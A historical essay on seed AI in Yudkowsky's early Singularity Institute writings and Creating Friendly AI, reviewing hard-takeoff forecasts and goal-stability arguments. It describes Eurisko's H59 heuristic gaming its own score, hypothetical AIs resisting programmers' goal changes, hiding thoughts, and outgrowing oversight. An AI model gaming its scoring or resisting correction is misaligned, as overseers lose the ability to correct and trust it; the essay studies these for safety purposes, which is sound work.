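# Seed AI in the Singularity Institute's writings, and what MIRI's 2014 technical agenda kept of it

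## Before 2001: What a seed AI is and who set out to build one

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence designed to understand its own workings and change them so that it keeps improving itself. The attraction is that programmers would only have to write something smaller and cruder than a human-level mind, and it would do the rest of the work itself. The American writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term in the late 1990s, and in 2000 he co-founded a nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to build one. The organisation renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and turned its research towards mathematics. Its technical agenda of December 2014 dealt with how to make very capable AI systems safe.

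Source code is the text that programmers write and that a computer translates into instructions it can run. Self-modification means that a program changes its own source code, or some other part of itself that governs how it works. This can be routine. A compiler, the program that does the translating, can translate its own source code, and if it is good at producing fast programs, the new copy of the compiler runs faster. Repeating the process brings no further gain, because the fast compiler applies the same tricks as the slow one. Recursive self-improvement is a more ambitious form of self-modification, in which each improvement makes the system better at finding the next one.

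### An old argument and a new word

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known argument for taking this seriously. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could design better machines than any human could. Those machines could design still better ones, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion".

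Good's argument has a gap because he does not address how hard each successive improvement would be. A machine might beat every human engineer and still be unable to design anything better than itself, or it might make one small improvement and then get stuck. Much of the later argument over seed AI is about this difficulty.

Good also had predecessors. The timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) goes back to John von Neumann, who argued in 1949 that above some critical level of complexity, machines could build machines more complex than themselves, and that the process could become explosive. Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers. Good had already written in 1959 about using a machine to design a better one. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) calls self-improving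 software a dream of computer scientists since the field began.

So the idea predates Yudkowsky, who credits the thesis to Good in a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, but he did claim the term "seed AI". On 7 September 1998 he announced a long web document, "Coding a Transhuman AI", to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to push past human limits with technology. His post, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, listed "The Art of Seed AIs" among several alternative titles and described the text as about half complete. He was four days short of nineteen, going by the birth date in the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki. He announced a rewritten version, 2.0a, on 18 May 2000 in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, which included the line "The theory of general intelligence has arrived."

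*Re: seed AI* (26 November 1999) discusses who coined the term. Yudkowsky had told the list that he invented it, and a member named Rob Harris replied that he had seen it on a philosophy list about eight months earlier. Harris had thought it was a flashy name for artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software. Yudkowsky answered that he had published the term before that, and that artificial-life researchers might have reinvented it with a different meaning. The September 1998 announcement supports his claim about the date, but somebody else may have used the phrase earlier.

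In the same exchange, Yudkowsky defined a seed AI as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Harris asked what "understand" meant. The definition depends almost entirely on that word, because a program that scrambles its own code at random also rewrites it. Yudkowsky referred him to a section of "Coding a Transhuman AI" on representing, noticing, understanding and inventing.

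He gave much the same definition in May 2000 in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, a notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. Once the Singularity Institute had tax-exempt status, in the spring of 2001, it was using a fuller definition, which Foresight's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* gives as "AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". This version mentions improvement explicitly and defines a seed AI by what its designers intend, so a program could count as one before it had improved itself.

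Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that already outdoes every human. He left the problem of building that first machine to brain science and expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". A seed AI, by contrast, begins below human level and is supposed to improve itself up to human intelligence and beyond, so the idea is both a plan for building the first machine and a forecast of what happens afterwards.

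### Why he expected a jump

"Coding a Transhuman AI" grew out of an attempt to answer an objection from the philosopher Max More about the Singularity, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's name for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. More was sure that human-level AI would come eventually, but doubted that drastically superhuman AI would follow immediately. Yudkowsky thought this was the best objection anyone had raised. He posted his reply, *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), about an hour after announcing "Coding a Transhuman AI". He had extracted the reply from a longer page, *Singularity Analysis* (1998), subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses".

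The reply relates three quantities: raw computing power, efficiency and intelligence. Efficiency is how much intelligence a program gets out of a given amount of computing power, so intelligence is the result of power and efficiency together. The loop comes from the further assumption that a more intelligent AI is better at optimising its own code. Better code raises efficiency, which produces more intelligence on the same hardware, and the AI can then improve its code again.

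Whether a loop like this takes off or stalls depends on how large each improvement is compared with the one before it, and Yudkowsky had no figures for that. Suppose the first improvement is worth one unit. If each improvement leads to another half as large, the gains run 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their total never exceeds 2. If each leads to another one and a half times as large, the gains run 1, 1.5, 2.25 and keep growing. He expected a seed AI to stall first and then take off.

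He thought the stall would come when the AI had to understand its own architecture, the overall design that makes its parts work together. Until then it could tune pieces of itself, but once it understood the architecture it could design new abilities and drastically rework old ones, and he thought it would then "go all the way". He expected a bottleneck "followed by a sharp snap upwards, rather than a steady increase". The snap would start somewhere below human intelligence, pass it rapidly, and halt only when the AI was clever enough to build its own advanced infrastructure quickly.

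Yudkowsky argued that human intelligence is poor evidence of where a seed AI would stop improving, because brains do not redesign themselves. Genes produce an algorithm that optimises itself and wires up the brain along lines the genes have set, but nothing the brain learns rewrites the genes. He conceded that the human level was a sensible guess, since humans all operate at roughly the same level of intelligence and that could mark a universal bottleneck. But he added that an AI with every human ability would already be well past human, because it would combine those abilities with the speed of ordinary algorithms. In particular, it would be a far better programmer than the job of enhancing it required.

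He then turned to hardware, where his answer was less one-sided. In one scenario, humans program so inefficiently that even a crude seed AI needs a hundred times the computing power of a brain. Once the AI understands its own architecture and becomes as efficient as a brain, it needs only 1% of the machine to maintain its old level of intelligence. That leaves the other 99% for becoming smarter, which allows an enormous jump in intelligence.

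In the other scenario the programmers are very good and reach human-equivalent ability on a tenth of a brain's computing power, which leaves the AI no inefficiency to exploit. It might stay at the human level for years, through two or three doublings of available computing power, before surpassing it. "I think ten years is the upper limit", he wrote.

That concedes much of More's point, since a decade at human level is hardly an immediate jump. Yudkowsky doesn't derive the ten-year figure either; at two years per doubling, three doublings take six years. He also allowed that the right limit on computing power could create a bottleneck almost anywhere. He gave a decent account of what the speed of self-improvement would depend on, but his confidence in the snap rested on the shape of curves that nobody had measured, for a kind of program that did not exist.

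### The case for a tool

Another contributor to the list, Billy Brown, asked in 1998 why anyone should build a seed AI. He agreed with Yudkowsky that humans could never impose lasting artificial constraints on a self-modifying system of that complexity, but he took this as a reason to build something else. His alternative would have no lasting goals. Someone would give it a single task, and it would stop running when the task was done. It would lack full self-awareness. It could write and modify other programs, including better AIs, but it could not recode itself while running. Brown expected such a tool to improve more slowly than a seed AI, but to arrive much sooner and with less danger.

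Yudkowsky replied that the parts Brown wanted to leave out were what made an AI useful. A program solves a hard problem by breaking it into smaller ones, and for that it probably needs subgoals, which it pursues only because they serve a further goal. Self-awareness was no easier to remove. If two modules of a program can examine each other, the program is already examining itself, whatever the programmers call the modules. Yudkowsky also asked how a program with no view of itself could document its redesigns well enough for humans to install them by hand.

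Yudkowsky's working example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised heuristics, or rules of thumb, for tasks from game-playing to chip design and tracked which ones worked best. He argued that Eurisko would collapse without its self-monitoring and self-improvement. Evidence from a real program was scarce in these debates, but this evidence supports a narrower claim than he needed. It suggests that a useful AI must monitor and adjust its own methods. It does not show that the AI must be free to rewrite its entire design, which was what worried Brown.

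Yudkowsky's other argument was strategic. Somebody would build a seed AI eventually, so for safety the questions that mattered were when and who.

### The Institute, the plan and the dates

By June 1999 people on the list were asking Yudkowsky whether he had started building a seed AI. In *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* (1999), he said he still lacked massive hardware, open-source volunteers able to write a new kind of software, and a computing community with the will to do it. In the meantime, he was designing a programming language. When asked what sort of environment the AI would live in, he said that code would already give it one richer than anything humans perceive.

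Yudkowsky developed these thoughts into a full strategy, which he announced on 1 January 2000 in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*. The document itself, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), begins with a race against nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom. Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would soon produce weapons capable of wiping out humanity, and that the way to prevent this was to create a smarter-than-human intelligence. He set 2010 as the target for a seed AI and preferred 2005. He said explicitly that these were deadlines for winning the race, not the most likely dates.

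Yudkowsky wrote then that a mind was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding, so he planned to spread the work across an industry. Volunteers would develop a core AI architecture in the open, as they had developed the Linux operating system. Its first commercial use would be helping programmers, starting with an intelligent debugger. If AI made software cheaper to write, companies would adopt it and pay to improve it, and their improvements would feed back into the shared architecture. Finally, a nonprofit would fund the last stage, the seed AI project itself, probably on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky pictured the nonprofit starting with one or two full-time developers and growing to a couple of dozen staff once it found a major sponsor.

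The nonprofit was founded on 27 July 2000. Timelines lists its founders as Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel). Its stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders called an AI "Friendly" if its actions benefit people and continue to do so as it changes itself.

Five weeks later, on 1 September, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan obsolete. The AI industry might be unnecessary, and the Institute did not intend to work in the open. Three stages of a seed AI, designed by one small private research team, would replace the long technological timeline. He kept the old strategy as a fallback. Eight months earlier, he had thought the job too big for any single project. He changed the plan because he now had a better understanding of seed AI, which he had set out in the second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", and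 he thought it might reduce the resources required.

Yudkowsky's forecast changed along with his plan. In January 2001 a list member, Jim Fehlinger, recalled that Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity had once been 2035, then 2025, and was now 2008. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001) that the date had changed mainly because he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-equivalent intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. He argued that the brain needs its vast parallelism largely to make up for the slowness of neurons, which run at about 200 steps a second. Nanotechnology and cognitive science had also moved faster than he expected. His main reason depended on an untested design. He told Fehlinger that the range still went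 up to 2020.

In a statement from this period, the Institute estimated that its "final-stage AI" would pass human level "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", but added that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, dates the statement to 2001 and counts it as a failed prediction. That seems right, since the Institute cancelled its programming language, Flare, in 2003 and had not built a seed AI by the end of 2020.

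Garfinkel also judges that the design work of those years has been of little clear use to AI development. He says that he picked unflattering examples and had not read "Coding a Transhuman AI", so his judgment of the designs deserves less weight than his judgment of the forecast date. One reader objected that the forecast was hedged, and that Yudkowsky was barely out of his teens when he made it and had long since disowned it. All of this is true. Yudkowsky tells visitors to his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. But the forecast can still be judged, because it gave a range that ended in 2020.

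Yudkowsky revisited his early forecasting in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay in dialogue form. In it he mentions "a certain teenaged futurist", his younger self, who in 1999 called 2020 the most realistic estimate for when a seed AI would surpass human intelligence. He doesn't defend the number, but he gives his younger self some credit for being wrong so plainly that he could notice it, and he refuses to conclude that nobody else can do better. Garfinkel complains that Yudkowsky's longer accounts of his early mistakes don't focus on bad forecasting. Yudkowsky instead faults his old plans to build an AI for ignoring how difficult, and how important, it would be to give it the right goals.

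## 2001: How a program that can rewrite its own goals was meant to keep them

On 15 June 2001 the Institute published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length document usually called CFAI. Yudkowsky assumed that somebody would build a seed AI, and set out to explain how it could stay Friendly once it could rewrite everything about itself, including its goals.

In 2001 Yudkowsky mainly wanted to work out how to build a system that wants to find out what Friendliness is, since such a system could repair its programmers' mistakes. He thought the lists people often start with, of things an AI should never do, were worse than useless without a theory of how the AI would learn and why it would want to. He settled for a rough working rule that the AI should not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration and should try to fulfil people's requests, and he revised that part of the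 theory in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004).

### Planning for the worst case

CFAI assumes that one seed AI goes through a hard takeoff, rising from below human level to far above it in weeks or hours, and then develops nanotechnology about as fast as physics permits. From then on it would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world", so nobody could step in to fix a serious mistake in its goals.

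That sounds like a reckless thing to base a safety plan on. Yudkowsky's defence was that a forecaster and an engineer mean opposite things by a "conservative" assumption. Take a toll bridge. For the revenue estimate, the conservative assumption is that half as many people drive across as the planners expect. For the design, it is that ten times as many do, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. He made the same reversal for AI in a table, and four of its rows run roughly like this:

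| | Conservative for a forecaster | Conservative for a designer of Friendly AI |
|---|---|---|
| How the AI improves itself | Slowly, with human help or real-world operations | Rapidly and under its own direction, with no human input during the changes |
| What it needs to get going | Nearly human intelligence | Only the ability to modify itself, without general intelligence |
| How long the takeoff lasts | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
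| Room for error | Someone can pull the plug on the first version | The first version to pass human level must contain no unrecoverable errors |

He added other worst cases, including that the AI could probably hide unFriendly thoughts if it tried and that the programmers would make fundamental philosophical errors. A short companion article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), applies the same reasoning to dates. It calls thirty years to AI a conservative forecast, but says a conservative safety researcher plans as if Friendly AI will be needed in five years.

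Yudkowsky also argued from the number of lives at stake. A few million lives would depend on a traffic-control AI and billions on a superintelligence, so by simple arithmetic a 0.1% chance of a superintelligence deserves as much preparation as the certainty of a traffic-control AI. (With six billion people alive, 0.1% is six million.) He said he was not that strict about arithmetic, but he thought the point held.

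The case for planning is stronger than Yudkowsky's forecast of a hard takeoff, because it holds even if that forecast is badly wrong. He pictured an extremely fast rise because, he wrote, "I think it's actually the most likely scenario". He based that belief on the same unmeasured curves as his 1998 argument.

But planning for the worst case leads a designer to distrust any safeguard that needs time, such as watching an AI for a year and fixing what goes wrong. That is a lot to give up if slow takeoffs are much more likely than fast ones. Yudkowsky would reply that a bridge built for tanks also carries minivans, though he admitted that designers can overdo it. He wasn't sure that any amount of programming or training could create lasting structures if the system that takes off is stupid enough. This doubt is hard to square with his own assumption that a system without general intelligence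 might start the process.

### Why a safeguard needs the AI's agreement

The seed AI in CFAI has full access to its own source code. An infant AI might do little more with that access than flip bits at random, but a mature one could run any instruction and change any byte of memory it can see. Because it could also change any code the programmers wrote to restrain it, Yudkowsky concluded, "You cannot coerce a self-modifying AI" (italics his).

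Yudkowsky argues that the AI would have no reason to change its goals. The AI knows that its actions come from its goals, so when it considers changing them, it predicts what a version of itself with the new goals would do and judges that prediction by the goals it has now. An AI that wants people to be safe will predict that a version indifferent to people would hurt some of them. Nothing prevents it from making the change, but it will reject the change as it would any other plan that hurts people.

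The same reasoning applies to which parts of the AI last. Suppose the programmers insert code that makes the AI believe the sky is green and ignore all evidence to the contrary. A young AI will believe it, but once the AI can examine its beliefs and their origins, it will find the anomaly and remove it. To survive repeated self-modification, a feature has to appear in the AI's model of itself, and the AI's current goals have to give it a reason to keep the feature. At first that reason may be only "the programmers say so", but someone eventually has to supply a fuller one.

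Yudkowsky's example of a feature that would last is a fast sorting algorithm. If someone replaced it with a slow one, the AI would switch back when it noticed. If its memory of the fast one were deleted too, the AI would eventually come up with a fast one again. It makes no difference whether a programmer or the AI invented the algorithm, because the AI would have got there anyway. He wanted safeguards to work the same way. Programmers would invent them a little before the AI would have, and an AI that lost them would rebuild them.

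Almost any AI, whatever its goals, has a use for faster sorting and can time algorithms to see which is fastest, but a safeguard against harming people is useful only to an AI that already cares about people. An unFriendly AI that deleted both would reinvent the sorting algorithm but not the safeguard. Yudkowsky knew this, and claimed only that an AI with a core of "seed Friendliness" would restore a deleted safeguard. The example therefore shows how an AI with good goals might keep its safeguards, but not how it would get those goals in the first place.

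Yudkowsky also objected that if an AI's goals conflict with a rule imposed from outside, every gain in its intelligence threatens the rule. The programmers then need a second rule to protect the first, and probably a third to stop the AI thinking about the second. He called this the Adversarial Swamp. An AI that shares the aim behind a safeguard would instead improve the safeguard as it became more intelligent.

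Yudkowsky thought an AI could accept a safeguard that limited its own power, and that people expected it to refuse because they assumed AIs are selfish in the way humans are. People automatically put themselves in the speaker's place, so when John Doe says that his philosophy is "look out for John Doe", Sally Smith hears advice to look out for Sally Smith. An AI need not do this. If asked about some other new and untested AI, a young Friendly AI will probably recommend safeguards. If it thinks about itself in the third person as well, it should recommend the same ones for itself. Yudkowsky called this agreement between programmer and AI "unity of will".

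As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI's goals will go wrong. A safeguard reduces useful work by one unit if the goals stay right and prevents a hundred units of harm if they don't. On average, it prevents five units of harm and loses a little under one unit of work, so an AI whose goal is the result, and not its own power, should choose the safeguard.

CFAI applies this at length to a rule against hiding anything from the programmers. The programmers compare what they see in the AI with what they intended, and correct the difference. These corrections make the AI Friendlier, so a Friendly AI that hid its thoughts would be damaging something it relies on. It should also distrust any future version of itself that decides hiding is justified, because that version is more likely to have gone wrong than to have found a good reason. It can therefore help build a safeguard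 that its future self cannot defeat. Yudkowsky suggested a "poor man's flight recorder", which would write a readable summary of the AI's thoughts to storage the AI could not alter, so that an intention to deceive would be recorded before the deception began. A full flight recorder would let engineers reconstruct the AI's exact state at any moment, but he thought the Institute couldn't afford one.

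The recorder shows that he was less opposed to constraints than his slogan suggests. CFAI asks that the AI agree to the recorder while its goals are still good. If those goals later go wrong, the new version will not agree to it and will see it only as an obstacle.

### Eurisko and the rule that took the credit

Eurisko, the heuristic-inventing program Yudkowsky had cited against Billy Brown in 1998, could already interfere with its own scoring. Yudkowsky thought it arguably marked the beginning of both seed AI and Friendly AI.

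In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat explained that his earlier program AM had found mathematical concepts by altering short pieces of code. He said it eventually failed because it could not discover new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Eurisko treated heuristics as concepts too, so a heuristic could examine and modify other heuristics or invent new ones. Every concept had a record with labelled slots, including one called Worth, which ran from 0 to 1000 and rose or fell with experience.

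Eurisko's best-known success was at a wargame, the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Eurisko designed fleets, fought simulated battles between them, and tried to derive design rules from the differences between winners and losers. Energy guns started with a Worth of 500 and fell to 100 once the simulations showed that enough armour made a ship immune to them. Most players brought about 20 huge ships to the 1981 US tournament. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the rules, and a new Eurisko fleet won again in 1982.

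Lenat said he went through the results after about every twelve hours of machine time, throwing out bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He credited himself with 60% of the win and Eurisko with 40%. He also said that Eurisko had discovered loopholes in the rules and very little about naval warfare. For example, a hit on a crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, so the ship could fight on unaffected.

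Eurisko recorded who or what had created each concept. The journalist George Johnson describes how, in the fleet work, these records all held Lenat's name at first, and how the names of heuristics appeared in more and more of them as the program went on. One of the first heuristics Eurisko produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see what was so good about it. After watching it carefully, they found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This required no intention to cheat, because the program favoured rules with high scores and the effect of H59 was to raise its own score.

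This kind of trick was hard to stop because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat put there. He eventually sealed off a small part of the program as a protected "meta-level" that no heuristic could change. He also reported a stranger bug. Eurisko produced a heuristic stating that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and that Eurisko should eliminate them, but this heuristic was itself among the first to be eliminated.

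Yudkowsky accepted that the sealed code had worked and thought the same fix would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but he denied that it could work in the long run. He argued, as he did against imposed rules in general, that an AI that understands its own design will treat the seal as one more thing its programmers did and will consider whether its goals support it. He also expected a mature AI to have good reasons to improve its goal system, and a permanent seal would prevent it from doing so.

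Yudkowsky proposed teaching the AI to avoid risky changes to its goals, instead of locking the code as Lenat had. The programmers tell a young AI that any change which refers to its goal system is probably harmful, and the AI doesn't make such a change if it cannot predict the consequences. In practice this is the same ban as Lenat's, but because it is part of the AI's knowledge, it can loosen as the AI gets better at predicting which changes are safe.

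Eurisko supports only part of this. It shows that even a program of limited intelligence can end up inflating its own score if it has access to the scoring. It also shows a lock working, since Lenat's paper describes no case of a heuristic breaking into the protected code. The claim that locks must fail concerns a far more capable system, which nobody had built. That claim is also close to being true by definition, because a seed AI has full access to its own code and a program with a locked section isn't quite a seed AI. This brings back Brown's question of why anyone should grant full access. Eurisko gives little reason to. It occasionally improved small, well-labelled pieces of its code, but Lenat wrote that its attempts to modify its own control code had "always resulted in bugs".

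Yudkowsky's other answer to H59 was a different architecture. Eurisko let each heuristic act on the program directly, whereas in CFAI a single decision process chooses every action, including every change to the AI itself, according to how well it serves the supergoals. These are the goals the AI pursues for their own sake. Subgoals cannot promote themselves. Suppose a subgoal has a 90% chance of serving its purpose. Changing the stored number to 100% would make the AI spend more effort on the subgoal without making it more useful, so a process that looks far enough ahead rejects the change.

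He concluded that Eurisko's trouble came from low intelligence, and that a moderately mature AI would recognise such tricks as bad. But intelligence can't be the whole answer, because H59 was nearly the best rule Eurisko had by the program's own Worth scores. Lenat could see that something was wrong because he knew what Worth was supposed to measure, whereas the program had only the scores.

### Goals that might be mistaken

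An AI needs some way to tell its goal apart from its record of the goal. Suppose it has a memory entry labelled "Friendliness". If it aims to satisfy whatever the entry contains, it can replace the contents with something easy and count that as success, which is H59's trick on a larger scale. If it aims to satisfy the description stored there now, the trick fails, because replacing that description would count as failure under it. But then the AI has a reason to defend the description against everyone, including its programmers.

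Yudkowsky illustrated this with an AI that has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3. The programmers want to remove G3. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue all three goals if it stops the programmers, but only G1 and G2 if it lets them proceed. The first outcome serves more of its current goals, so it stops the programmers.

*What is Friendly AI?* gives a more everyday example. An AI in a car factory has the supergoal of painting cars green, and the factory decides to switch to red. The AI predicts that after the change it would paint cars red, which is a failure by its current supergoal, so it resists. It would not resist if painting cars green were only a subgoal, because a subgoal can be wrong, and keeping a wrong one doesn't help the AI achieve its supergoal. An AI that paints cars green because customers want green cars will switch to red when it learns that they want red ones.

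Yudkowsky wanted an AI to treat its supergoals the way it treats its beliefs about the world. Under what he called "external reference semantics", the stored description of a supergoal is the AI's best guess about something external, just as its belief about the colour of the sky is a guess about the actual sky. The guess has a probability, and what the programmers type is evidence about whether it is right. A correction from them therefore helps the AI pursue what it was aiming at all along.

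A single statement from a programmer can be strong enough evidence to reverse the AI's opinion. In his worked example, the AI starts out 90% sure that an action is Friendly. It expects the programmers to object to nine out of ten unFriendly actions and to condemn a Friendly one only once in ten thousand times. Then a programmer types that the action is unFriendly. Out of 100,000 such cases, the programmer would correctly call the action unFriendly in 9,000 and condemn a Friendly action by mistake in 9, so the AI should now consider the action 99.9% likely to be unFriendly.

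Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to keep its programmers able to communicate with it. If its description of Friendliness is 90% likely to be correct, and a plan is 90% likely to fit that description, the plan is 81% likely to be Friendly. In most decisions the doubt about the description makes no difference, because it lowers the score of every option equally, but it matters when an option would cut the AI off from its programmers. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI unsure between two versions of Friendliness has a 50% chance of choosing correctly by itself and a 90% chance if it asks its programmers, so silencing them would be a bad plan by the AI's own standards.

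An AI that is uncertain of its goals might accept correction without anybody forcing it to. The uncertainty has to be there early. *What is Friendly AI?* points out that an AI that is certain of its goals will also resist being made uncertain, although an infant AI is unlikely to resist with much success.

Yudkowsky said that probabilistic supergoals without the rest of his design are "not safe". A number doesn't become a probability just because programmers call it one, and if certain keystrokes raise or lower it, the AI may end up aiming for the keystrokes. He illustrated the danger with imaginary conversations. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of him. After a patch, it concludes that its real goal must be his satisfaction with its goals, and offers to rewire his brain to make him as satisfied as possible. A better design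 accepts the correction, but by then it has already transformed the Midwest, and only the last version stops to check what the programmer meant.

Yudkowsky still needed to explain why the programmers' words count as evidence at all. He called his explanation "causal validity semantics". The AI treats its goals and its code as the result of fallible people trying to write something. If a stray q turns "friendly" into "frqendly", it makes sense to take the q out. The AI should treat errors in its own goals and architecture the same way, by asking what its makers would have written if they had done the job properly. If the programmers said that causal validity semantics was itself a bad idea, the AI would ideally remove it, but it would be relying on causal validity semantics to understand why it should listen to them.

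### What has to be right beforehand

The argument that a Friendly AI will keep its goals applies equally well to other goals. An AI that wanted only green cars would protect that goal just as carefully. So the argument is reassuring only if the AI starts with the right goals, or goals close enough for it to repair, and judges proposed changes correctly.

Yudkowsky hoped that a rough starting point would be enough. He wanted the programmers' only choice to be whether to make the AI Friendly, so that any competent team that chose to do so would arrive at the same result. One reason for this hope was that moral disagreements often contain disagreements about facts. He imagined a planet with two hostile parties, one insisting that everyone drive on the right and the other on the left. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so an AI could settle the dispute by finding out which side is safer. He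 also expected different people's reasoning to become more alike as an AI corrected the errors in it, and selfish preferences to cancel out when the AI considered humanity as a whole.

But accident statistics cannot settle many moral disputes, and he conceded that "some amount of correct Friendliness content is required" to find the solution. CFAI gives no way to measure how much. Its standard for enough agreement at the end is low for something with nearly absolute physical power. The agreement need only match what people already have on easy cases, such as whether an AI may exterminate humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis.

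Judging changes correctly is just as demanding. Suppose an AI makes a thousand changes to itself, and each has a 0.1% chance of damaging its goals without the AI noticing. It has only about a 37% chance of keeping its goals intact, and once they are damaged, it judges the next change by the damaged goals. Yudkowsky recommended that the AI look especially far ahead before changing its goal system, and never change it out of habit. For the riskiest exercises, he recommended one set of checks strong enough for problems twice as bad as expected, and a backup set for problems ten times as bad. If the weaker set fails, the project should abandon the exercise or at least strengthen the backup. These checks would catch many ordinary errors, but they do less against a misconception, because the same mind may design both sets and overlook the same thing in each.

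Because the goal system evaluates its own parts, Yudkowsky accepted that some circularity "may be irreducible". He hoped that a sufficiently rich system that explicitly treated circular reasoning as undesirable would have no reason to judge itself leniently. He called this process renormalization. In 2001 he described his conclusion about it as "very tentative" and expected it to need correction, and he later rejected the whole approach.

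The AI's trust in its programmers is also circular. It believes what they type because they have told it that what they type is reliable. If it later learns about human nature and decides there is a 0.2% chance that they are hopelessly biased, its confidence in anything they say cannot rise above 99.8%, no matter how often they insist. Ordinary mistakes would do limited damage, but a deliberate lie about something basic, backed by more lies, could make the AI doubt nearly everything it had learned from them. Yudkowsky therefore told programmers never to overstate their confidence to an AI. This is good advice, but it also means that the design's safety depends on the honesty of the people using it.

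All of these defences have to be in place before a hard takeoff becomes possible, and nobody knows when that is. Yudkowsky thought Lenat had taken a real, though tiny, risk when he first switched on Eurisko, because nothing like it had ever run before. He compared this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They reportedly put the chance at three in a million, and still wrote a paper with the calculations. Eurisko's only safeguard was that a takeoff was impossible, and as far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had thought about the danger.

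Adding uncertain goals to a program like Eurisko would not have made it safe either, because of what Yudkowsky called the Bayesian Boundary. The AI listens to its programmers because they might tell it something it doesn't know. A superintelligence may eventually understand them well enough to predict everything they would say, so that their actual words give it almost no new information and it no longer has a reason to wait for them. CFAI answers that by then the AI should have absorbed how its programmers reason about right and wrong, so that it can correct itself as they would have.

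That may work if the AI has absorbed the programmers' reasoning accurately. If it hasn't, it will already have predicted their objections and decided how to treat them. Uncertainty about goals thus makes an AI open to correction only while it still has something to learn from people, which falls well short of what MIRI's later work calls corrigibility. CFAI does have the programmers ask the AI to hold off on a hard takeoff while they catch up, which the Alignment Forum's summary of the document, *Creating Friendly AI*, describes as a "controlled ascent". But this works only if the AI is already inclined to grant the request.

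## 2002: How self-improvement was expected to build up

In CFAI, Yudkowsky explained how a seed AI might keep its goals while it rewrote itself, but he said much less about how the rewriting would get started. He took that up in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (LOGI; Yudkowsky 2002), which he wrote for a book edited by the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin and published in 2007. Most of LOGI is a theory of how minds work. The third and last part is about seed AI, and covers what might happen once somebody has a working general intelligence with access to its own code.

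The theory divides a mind into five levels, each resting on the one below. The lowest is code, which does the job that neurons do in a brain. The other four, in ascending order, are the senses, concepts that the mind abstracts from what it senses, thoughts that combine concepts, and deliberation, the chains of thought that explain, plan and design. For example, when people picture a triangular light bulb, the concept "triangular" reshapes their stored image of a bulb, and some people round off the corners because sharp glass cuts. Yudkowsky thought the most damaging mistake in AI had been to skip the lower levels and write "light bulb" into a program as a mere label. On his account, no single trick produces intelligence, so programmers have to build a lot of machinery before the system has any intelligence to apply to its own code.

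### A mind that helps with its own design

Yudkowsky began with evolution, which he treated as the limiting case of design, a designer with no intelligence. Mutations are random, and selection acts without foresight, only on how well the whole organism reproduces. Over enough time this produces an enormous amount of fine-tuning, but almost never a change that needs several alterations at once, each harmful without the others.

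His best example is the genetic code. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, and the 64 possible triplets specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many triplets are duplicates. If a duplicate came to specify a new amino acid, bodies could make new kinds of protein. But that triplet already occurs all over the genome, so the switch would wreck existing proteins unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. A programmer with the same problem would first replace every old occurrence, then make the switch.

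The older parts of the human brain evolved long before anyone could deliberate, and Yudkowsky thought the 50,000 to 100,000 years since modern humans appeared were too few to rework them. An AI project could instead start with a complete set of crude parts that together form a very stupid mind, then use whatever intelligence that mind has to improve the parts. He described the result as a mind "built in its own presence".

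Yudkowsky admitted that an AI would have to understand itself to improve itself as a whole, and that a weak AI couldn't understand such a complicated system. So at first it would work only on small pieces of itself, where the programmers could supply a clear measure of success. This would still be useful, because a program can keep making small adjustments without getting bored as a person would.

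Self-improvement was expected to build up because the AI could rework the same part of itself more than once. Suppose the AI speeds up the routine that retrieves its memories. The programmers wrote the original, but the new version is partly the AI's own work. If the AI later gets smarter for any reason, including a change the programmers made elsewhere, it can improve the routine further. Yudkowsky called this "self-encapsulation". The more parts the AI has already reworked, the more places where a gain in intelligence can lead to another gain.

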